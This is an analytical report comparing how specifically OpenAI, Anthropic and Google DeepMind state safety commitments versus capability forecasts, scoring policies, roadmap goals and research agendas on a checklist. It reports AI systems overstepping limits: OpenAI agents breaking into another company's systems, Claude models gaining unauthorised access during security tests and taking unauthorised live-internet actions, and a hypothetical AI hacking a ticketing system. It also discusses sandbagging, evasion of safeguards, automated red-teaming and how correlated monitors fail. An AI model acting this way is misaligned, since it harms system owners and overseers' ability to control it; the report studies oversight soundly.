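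This rule scores five points out of six. It has a named system, a time limit, responsible teams and a required response, and it is testable because an auditor with the logs could check whether the teams acted in time. It loses the point for a trigger because outsiders can't see the alarms. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. This computing runs a control measure, whereas the 20 per cent in the Superalignment pledge was for alignment research.

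So OpenAI's current safety rule for alarms is more specific than its milestone for 2028. The rule applies to training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools, and OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's work with tools. The rule would probably also help with an automated researcher, but part of it relies on the written reasoning that Pachocki says is becoming less useful.

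### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is supposed to settle such questions in advance. OpenAI first published it in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It covers three tracked categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards that minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs.

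In the earlier version, OpenAI promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The 2025 version replaced this simpler rule with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and added the exception for when a competitor has already released something comparable.

Some risks have no threshold. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and evasion of safeguards into separate "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. These abilities are among those that would matter most if an automated researcher were misaligned.

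The July 2026 incident showed how hard it was for outsiders to apply the Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) asked experts afterward whether OpenAI had already crossed it. One thought the threshold might require a more serious vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. At the time, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High.

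In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days, with stronger safeguards. This was consistent with the framework, which has not treated Critical as an automatic ban on release since its 2025 rewrite.

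*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. For cybersecurity, OpenAI published many of the details only in August and September 2026, when it had a model that needed them. If it does the same for self-improvement, the public will learn what safeguards an automated researcher requires at about the time OpenAI builds one.

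It is also unclear who does OpenAI's preparedness work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team behind the framework. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Plans published since September 2026

In August OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, without giving a date. It followed this on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to operate, like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This gives the rule a clear trigger, because a training run either has the documents or it doesn't. But OpenAI called full safety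 cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

The company's November statements are most precise about stopping AI systems. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page lists as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives some of the details. OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, a limit that an outside tester could check.

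OpenAI has been slower to say when it would hold back from building a more capable model. In October, it proposed detailed cybersecurity policies in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* and promised concrete proposals for pacing AI development "soon". Altman and Brockman then proposed shared limits, which are only partly worked out. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they want the first safety check to assess how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model has reached a limit, they suggest using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They did not specify what level would trigger the check or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

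## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap: dated safety goals and a retired alignment goal

OpenAI published its most exact safety rules after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead tried to set safety goals in advance, publishing them with target dates and reporting whether it met them. But Anthropic introduced these goals in the same policy in which it dropped its promise to pause, and in October it retired the only goal about alignment.

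### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, mainly addresses people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) explained the new version, it acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to add details as it learned what later models could do.

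The old promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the conditions much more prominent. It says the company will delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses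 its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs no more, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that these rules leave out the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safety measures. The policy doesn't require a delay in that case. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to do so.

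Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what anyone else does. It turned stronger security, enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry. To make up for the weaker promises, it added regular risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

### The case against early commitments

Besides its worry about pausing alone, Anthropic gave reasons for the change that concern how specific a safety plan can be. In 2023 it had hoped that its thresholds would make danger easy to recognise. By 2026, Anthropic explained, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more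 powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Some of the expected safeguards also looked impossible for one company to provide. The research institute RAND had concluded that it was "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

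Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, argues more broadly that a public safety promise works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. His main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to build it, including those that ran the product and dealt with annoyed customers. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, it was harder for any of them to ignore it.

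Karnofsky was less sure about the effect on security. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures that seemed important for reaching ASL-3, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He considered these limits a reasonable bet, but worried that they had taken effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attacks.

Karnofsky thought the higher levels did more harm. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing development just as much. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. The people assessing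 new models were also under pressure to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold, because the opposite finding could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a detailed case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of misalignment. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, but version 3 then removed both the threshold and the duty to make that case. Karnofsky's supporters can cite this as an example of a rule that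 put pressure on honest assessment, while critics can reply that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to apply.

Karnofsky's argument is compatible with making specific plans. The requirements he thought did the most damage were binding but vague, because Anthropic had never properly defined ASL-4 or ASL-5. The data limits are a better example of a specific measure that he worried was misdirecting effort, though he was unsure about it. As a remedy, he chose goals that were more specific than the old requirements, covered a shorter period and could be changed.

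Zvi answers that outsiders valued the fixed levels because, once safeguards became expensive, Anthropic would have to pay for them or admit that it had broken its word. Under version 3, Anthropic mostly promises to make a strong argument for safety, and it judges for itself whether the argument is strong.

GovAI reacted badly to the change at first, then came to view it more favorably. Its analysts had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they thought a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that no risk report could. They suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its new goals.

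That suggestion exposes a gap in Karnofsky's argument. He gives good reasons for abandoning requirements that Anthropic can't meet, but they don't explain why it shouldn't bind itself to goals it is highly confident of meeting. His best reply is that priorities change, so a team that must finish a promised project may have to neglect a more useful one. Anthropic faced such a choice within three months.

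### Goals that Anthropic has closed

Anthropic set its first goals on 19 February 2026. It logs every change to them, including the correction of a mistyped date. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording so that readers can compare each goal with its result.

| Goal | Target date | Stated test | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention study | 1 April 2026 | A finished internal report | High | Finished on 29 March |
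| Launch of security "moonshots" | 1 April 2026 | One to three projects under way | High | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Mock secure research environment, phase 1 | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | Inventory of components, with early estimates of cost and time | Not stated | "Broadly achieved" |
| Provable inference | 30 September 2026 | A prototype | Not stated | Prototype in use |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Publication of proposals | Not stated | Complete as of 8 July |
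| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Report comparing it with the bug bounty | Moderate | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Several, mostly without a measurable standard | Moderate to high | Retired on 19 October |

The data retention study concerned how long Anthropic keeps customers' conversations. Many customers want it to keep none, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised that after the study it would either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it chose not to set one. It had started a major project on retention for certain future models, and thought its internal processes would put enough pressure on staff without a public deadline. This fulfilled the promise, but Anthropic did not tell the public what it would change or when.

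The moonshots are ambitious projects to protect Anthropic against the best-resourced attackers. One was to build a small imitation of the company's research systems under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside world. On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the same people to work on basic security improvements across the company. After initial discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Karnofsky had argued for this flexibility, but an outsider can't tell whether the basic improvements did more for safety.

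By October Anthropic had built a prototype of the isolated systems and listed the controls they would need. Most of the work went into testing how much the systems would slow staff down, but Anthropic published no figure for the lost productivity. It gave physical security less attention than it had planned. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so the work has apparently made it less sceptical of isolation.

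The other moonshot, provable inference, addresses the risk of an attacker secretly altering a model after training. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

The red-teaming goal produced the clearest result. Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses, in this case the classifiers that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people who entered its bug bounties between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions that the classifiers were supposed to block, each tested on three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other.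 It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

This is impressive, but it doesn't quite match what Anthropic promised. Anthropic had said its method would cover both chemical and biological weapons, but it reported results only for biological ones. It had also promised to match the collective abilities of all the participants. Beating the best entry on each question is a demanding standard, but hundreds of people together may still find a wider variety of weaknesses. The claim that its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" is Anthropic's own judgment, and it has promised a longer account. The goal also covers only how good the attacker is, so Anthropic could meet it without making the classifiers any harder to break.

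Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as the set of proposals promised in its policy goal. That goal only required Anthropic to publish proposals, so it was hard to fail.

### Goals that are still open

As of 24 November, Anthropic listed five unfinished goals:

- 15 December 2026: a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies
- 1 January 2027: a system that investigates attacks on Anthropic's products with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of those products
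- 1 January 2027: central records of all critical AI development work at the company, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- 15 January 2027: a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development
- 1 July 2027: a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements

The goal for internal records matters most for control, because it would help Anthropic notice a model sabotaging its own successors. Anthropic calls having complete records an "eyes on everything" state. In its policy, it plans to "achieve" that state, but in the goal's title it commits only to "moving toward" it, which it could do for years without completing the records.

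The security goal will be the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted parts of the public Roadmap and they cannot confirm what a strong majority of the improvements amounts to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, receives the complete version. Anthropic says that since April the trust can also request an external review of the company's risk reports. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the security of its computing platforms.

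The goal about pace was much vaguer at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said it would "take actions" to help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown, "without being more specific". Four months later, Anthropic had set a date. Even so, it would miss the goal only if it neither published a proposal nor explained why it decided not to.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. These overlap with both unfinished policy goals, but he called them an "early outline". He also said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

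In the same essay, he announced that for the first 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that the delay could grow over time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also covered a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

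The 14-day rule earns three points on the checklist, for a named object, a quantity and a test. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check whether staff had obeyed it, but outsiders can't see when training ends, and Amodei named no owner or penalty. The rule is precise but may be far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that its inadequacy left him nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six waiting periods would add at most 84 days, and Anthropic could keep using its older models for research throughout. Amodei called the rule a small first step and an experiment.

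### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes what kind of entity it wants its Claude models to be and what principles they should follow. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of making sure that it trained and tested Claude in line with this document, with a target date of 1 October. The promise had several parts:

- Keep the public version of the Constitution up to date.
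- Check a representative sample of the examples and rewards used in the later stages of training, looking for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect.
- Assess each significantly more capable model before its public release, using both its behaviour and interpretability research.
- Thoroughly test the company's own arguments that its models are aligned, probably by seeing whether its methods catch models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.
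- Publish the findings.

Anthropic had high confidence that it could do the assessments without interpretability, and moderate confidence about the interpretability work and the checks on training data. It wanted interpretability to add "meaningful signal" beyond what behaviour alone showed, but set no standard for this. It also did not say how many misaligned models its methods had to catch, or how much testing would count as thorough.

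Until July, Anthropic had to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the version it used internally. After that, the 90 days began only when it deployed a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this change a clarification, but it gives the company more time.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic reported on each part. It said it had kept the Constitution current and included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had also checked a sample of the training data, but found nothing that existing reviews were missing, so it stopped running the check routinely. When Anthropic recently repeated the check, it again flagged nothing.

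Anthropic had therefore done much of what it promised, though it admitted one shortfall and had dropped one procedure after trying it. It retired the goal "in its current form" while it reflected on which goals are most effective for alignment, but it did not declare the goal complete or set a new date for the unfinished testing. It said that it would publish more of its thinking.

This explanation is consistent with Karnofsky's argument. Staff who keep running a check that never finds anything could probably do something more useful, and a public goal can pressure them to continue. But the check may have found nothing either because the training data contained no serious conflicts with the Constitution or because Claude couldn't recognise them. Anthropic could find out which by planting conflicts in the data and counting how many the check caught. It reported no such test when it retired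 the goal.

Events that summer had already given Anthropic reasons to keep an alignment goal. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. In both cases the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

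These incidents did not violate the alignment goal, which was mostly a commitment to follow procedures. Anthropic could run every assessment and publish every finding even if its models kept behaving badly. It had also described a longer-term aim that came closer to measuring alignment itself. Under that aim, Claude in real use should egregiously violate the Constitution only rarely, or only after an explicit jailbreak, at least in ways that Claude could detect. Anthropic set neither a maximum rate nor a date for this aim. With both, it would have been a natural replacement for the retired goal.

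The remaining public commitment is to update the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. It scores well on the checklist because it names a document, a recognisable trigger and a time limit, and is easy to test. But it only requires Anthropic to publish what it wants Claude to be like, not to show whether Claude is actually like that.

Anthropic continued its alignment work after retiring the goal. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes systematic alignment assessments among the company's plans for when AI can automate research, and Anthropic still expects to be carrying them out consistently by then. The policy lists these assessments among "the goals listed above", although the goal they belonged to is no longer on the list.

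Anthropic's policy makes it harder to drop a goal quietly. The company has said it will strive not to weaken its goals simply because it can't achieve them, and it must discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap in its risk reports. The next risk report should therefore give a fuller explanation of the shortfall in testing.

### Are Anthropic's capability forecasts more precise?

Anthropic gives exact days for its safety goals, but its capability forecasts are much less precise. Its forecast of automated research "as soon as early 2027" gives only the earliest likely date, so it wouldn't clearly be wrong if nothing of the kind happened until 2029. According to Verdict, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested in June 2026 that some models could be capable of recursive self-improvement within two years. Amodei's forecasts cover even longer periods. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace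 the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

The company is more exact about what has already happened. The Council on Foreign Relations recounted that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80 per cent of the company's code. These figures support the idea that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. Some researchers distrust the forecasts altogether. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said that the big companies were joining a "hype train". The article also notes that the warning came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the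 public.

Anthropic's safety policy best defines what the company is forecasting, because its test for doubled progress has a baseline. That baseline is the fastest rate of progress Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for its automated researcher.

In the table below, Anthropic's duty to discuss missed goals in a risk report counts as a consequence of failure, although a mild one.

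| Feature | Automated research forecast | Red-teaming goal | Alignment goal until October 2026 | Alignment plan since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | AI that automates research (1) | Automated attacker (1) | Checks on training and models (1) | Publication about future goals (1) |
| Date or trigger | As soon as early 2027 (1) | 1 January 2027 (1) | 1 October 2026 (1) | "In the future" (0) |
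| Quantity | Doubled rate of progress (1) | None (0) | None for the main checks (0) | None (0) |
| Test of success | Comparison with past progress (1) | Comparison with bug bounty (1) | No standard for "thoroughly" (0) | None (0) |
| Resources or owner | None (0) | None (0) | None (0) | None (0) |
| Consequence of failure | None (0) | Discussion in a risk report (1) | Discussion in a risk report (1) | None (0) |
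| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

There is no specificity gap for red-teaming, and a stricter marker who did not accept "as soon as" as a date would rate the safety goal as more specific. For alignment, the gap was one point until October and has been three points since. Redaction probably does not explain this, because Anthropic says it is still deciding on its new alignment goals.

Anthropic describes its plans for computing power more exactly than the rest of its capability plans. In October 2025 it announced a deal with Google, worth tens of billions of dollars, for up to one million specialised AI chips. It expected the deal to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. That announcement would score five, missing only a consequence of failure. In the Roadmap, Anthropic mentions its growing data centres only as a reason to improve security.

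The contrast in dates comes partly from the nature of the work. Anthropic can decide to finish a report or build a monitoring system by a certain day, but nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough. Alignment also depends on unsolved research, which would be a reason for Anthropic to be vague about it. But Anthropic also called red-teaming "a research problem" whose progress would be hard to predict. It still set a date and a test for that work, with moderate confidence that it would succeed, and finished almost three months early.

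For red-teaming, the bug bounty gave Anthropic a human performance to beat. Anthropic has no equally convenient benchmark for alignment, but it had already said that egregious violations should be rare in real use, and it could count the violations it detects. It could set a public target for the rate of detected violations, state only moderate confidence in meeting it, and explain what happened if it missed.

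How much the omission matters depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its current approaches, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are beyond those approaches. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as the first of five pillars by which the company defines success. Since October, the Roadmap has contained no dated alignment goal that would advance this pillar.

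## Google DeepMind: broad forecasts and a detailed research agenda

OpenAI gave dates for its research milestones, and Anthropic for its safety goals. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, has mostly not published dated goals. Its best-known claims about future capabilities are forecasts its cofounder, Demis Hassabis, makes in interviews. Its fullest account of future safety work is a 145-page research agenda, which explains many methods but gives no dates for when they will be ready. DeepMind is a good test of the critics' claim because its capability plans may be as vague as its safety plans.

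### Hassabis's forecasts

During 2026 Hassabis repeatedly brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Occasion | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| Davos, January | "Five to 10 years" | 2031 to 2036 |
| Interview, April | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| Stanford talk, published in June | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| Interview, October | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

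The January forecast comes from a World Economic Forum transcript, and the Stanford one from a transcript by McDowell (2026). The other two appear in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), which took the October forecast from The Wall Street Journal. The latest date in Hassabis's range moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months.

The January forecast was already unclear. The moderator in Davos reminded Hassabis that he had once given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of the decade, and Hassabis replied that his timeline was about the same. Later in the discussion he said five to ten years. The two answers conflict, because the end of the decade was less than five years away.

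His definition of AGI also varies. He described it to The Wall Street Journal as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and in Davos he included working robots. DeepMind's safety researchers use a lower standard, AI that is at least as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the lower standard years before meeting the higher one, so the same forecast could look right or wrong depending on the definition.

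Hassabis has suggested a test for AGI, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Researchers would give an AI system only the physics known in the early twentieth century and check whether it can arrive at Einstein's theories. This is a much clearer test than OpenAI has offered for its automated researcher. But it covers only part of Hassabis's definition, because a system could pass it and still lack many ordinary human abilities.

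It is also unclear how far he speaks for the company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he stepped down as chief executive in August after model delays and a string of high-profile departures. He became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind (*Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026). Hassabis said at the time that AGI was "close at hand". His October forecast is a very well-informed personal prediction, not a target that DeepMind has promised to reach.

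### Missing breakthroughs and self-improvement

In Davos, Hassabis said AGI might still need "one or two missing ingredients". He said current systems could solve existing problems, but coming up with the right question or a new theory was much harder for them. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that continual learning, or learning after training ends, "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once.

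These details are useful because outsiders could watch for each missing ability. But Hassabis did not say when he expected any of them or which were essential, so if AGI has not arrived by late 2029, nobody will be able to tell from his forecasts which part went wrong.

Hassabis was similarly cautious about recursive self-improvement. He called it a loop "that we're all working on" and said it was unknown whether AI could close it without people. He expected it to work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly. In the natural sciences someone may have to run an experiment, and in robotics the hardware limits the pace. He thought closing the loop might require AGI in some fields. He gave no date, whereas OpenAI has given one for its poorly defined automated researcher.

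He also said it might be good to go slightly slower than even he had forecast, so that society could prepare, but that this would require coordination. By October he was forecasting a considerably faster pace.

### Plans with dates

Google and its sister companies can be much more exact about commercial projects. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet created from DeepMind in 2021 and Hassabis also leads, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. According to 澎湃新闻, it planned to apply for its first clinical trial and begin testing in people by the end of the year. This plan scores four on the six-feature checklist because it has a named object, a date and a responsible company, and regulators will know whether Isomorphic applied.

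Computing power, which Hassabis in April called the biggest bottleneck, is another example. Google's agreement to supply Anthropic with AI chips is as specific as anything OpenAI has announced about its data centres, but neither plan shows what DeepMind's own models will be able to do.

### The April 2025 safety paper

DeepMind published its research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security*, in April 2025. It begins from five assumptions, each of which affects the kind of safety work that makes sense:

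- Developers will keep using broadly the same machine learning methods, so techniques that work on today's models are worth improving.
- AI will not stop at human ability, so people will need help to judge its work.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible, so developers need methods they can apply at short notice.
- AI may speed up AI research, leaving people less time to deal with each new problem.
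- Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase, so researchers can try out safeguards on weaker models first.

The last two assumptions are compatible, but together they are less reassuring than the last one alone. If AI made research ten times as productive, progress could still be smooth relative to the effort put in, but ten years of it would happen in one. Researchers could still test their safeguards at every step, but they would have a tenth of the time to do it.

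Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) summarise the paper for general readers in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. They divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks (harms for which no single person or system is responsible). The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. DeepMind's strategy against misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, is to identify dangerous abilities and restrict access to them. DeepMind also wants to stop people from stealing the model and removing its safeguards.

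Dragan and colleagues illustrate misalignment with an AI that, when asked to book cinema tickets, hacks into the ticketing system to take seats other people have already booked. Restricting who can use the AI won't solve this, because the user did nothing wrong.

DeepMind's first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model to pursue the right goals. As with OpenAI's Superalignment programme, the obstacle is that people struggle to judge work beyond their own abilities. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, even expert Go players didn't realise how good it was. Like OpenAI's team, DeepMind plans to use scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems. Researchers then have to choose training examples that prepare the model for the wide range of situations it will meet in use.

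MONA, a DeepMind method, deals with long plans that people can't follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a model for a series of actions that ends well, even if nobody understands why the model took them. MONA rewards each step separately, partly according to whether an overseer thinks it will be useful later. This gives the model little incentive to take steps whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand. The likely drawback is that the model may also miss good plans that the overseer can't recognise.

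The second line of defence is designed to work even if this training fails. Another AI system monitors the model's actions, and ordinary computer security limits the damage the model can do. If the monitor isn't sure that an action is safe, it should reject the action or flag it for further review.

Two lines of defence provide less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose training fails to prevent one harmful action in ten, and the monitor misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, one in a hundred gets through. If the monitor is a similar model with the same blind spots, close to one in ten could get through. DeepMind has not published a rate that its defences must achieve.

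### Technical detail and commitment

The paper contains far more safety research than OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment announcement, but OpenAI committed to more. It set a deadline, pledged a share of its computing power and named two leaders. DeepMind described possible solutions at length but set no deadline, budget or required result for them.

Explaining how a safety method would work doesn't commit a company to any particular action. For example, DeepMind explains that an uncertain monitor should reject or flag an action. To hold the company to this, a reader would also need to know which models it will monitor, from when, how many harmful actions the monitor may miss, and what happens if it misses more. DeepMind could answer all of these questions in a single paragraph, and a much longer explanation of how monitors work might still not answer them.

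The detail in DeepMind's paper still probably makes it more useful than OpenAI's promise was for the outside criticism that Hobbhahn wanted. A researcher can dispute one of the five assumptions or look for a way to defeat MONA, but could not test a pledge of 20 per cent of computing power in the same way.

DeepMind has the same reason as Anthropic not to promise results. Dragan and colleagues call their approach a roadmap for "the many challenges that remain open". But DeepMind could commit to a specific number of staff, an amount of computing power or a date for its next progress report without knowing whether the research will succeed.

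### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind sets out its commitments in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy it first published in May 2024. This version came out on 17 April, and the company still listed it as the newest in late July. Google DeepMind promises to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

The framework has two kinds of capability threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind has defined such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A tracked capability level, which DeepMind introduced in version 3.1, marks a danger that is "significant but not severe".

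DeepMind doesn't test continuously, so a model could pass a critical level between two assessments. To prevent this, the company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model reaches this threshold, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model reaches the critical level, DeepMind has to produce a safety case.

Two of the critical levels concern recursive self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

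Anthropic's thresholds are similar but more exact. Anthropic specifies a doubling of progress, while DeepMind says only "substantially". Anthropic also counts models that cost up to five times as much as the people they replace, so a model that could do all the research at three times the human cost would reach Anthropic's threshold but probably not DeepMind's.

The timing of DeepMind's tests is a further weakness. The company promises a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, apart from some low-risk releases. But an automated researcher could be dangerous while only Google's staff are using it. DeepMind partly addressed this in version 3.0 of its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that DeepMind would extend safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research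 abilities. DeepMind can also use evidence of how much its own research has accelerated. Neither measure sets a fixed date for testing a model before staff begin using it.

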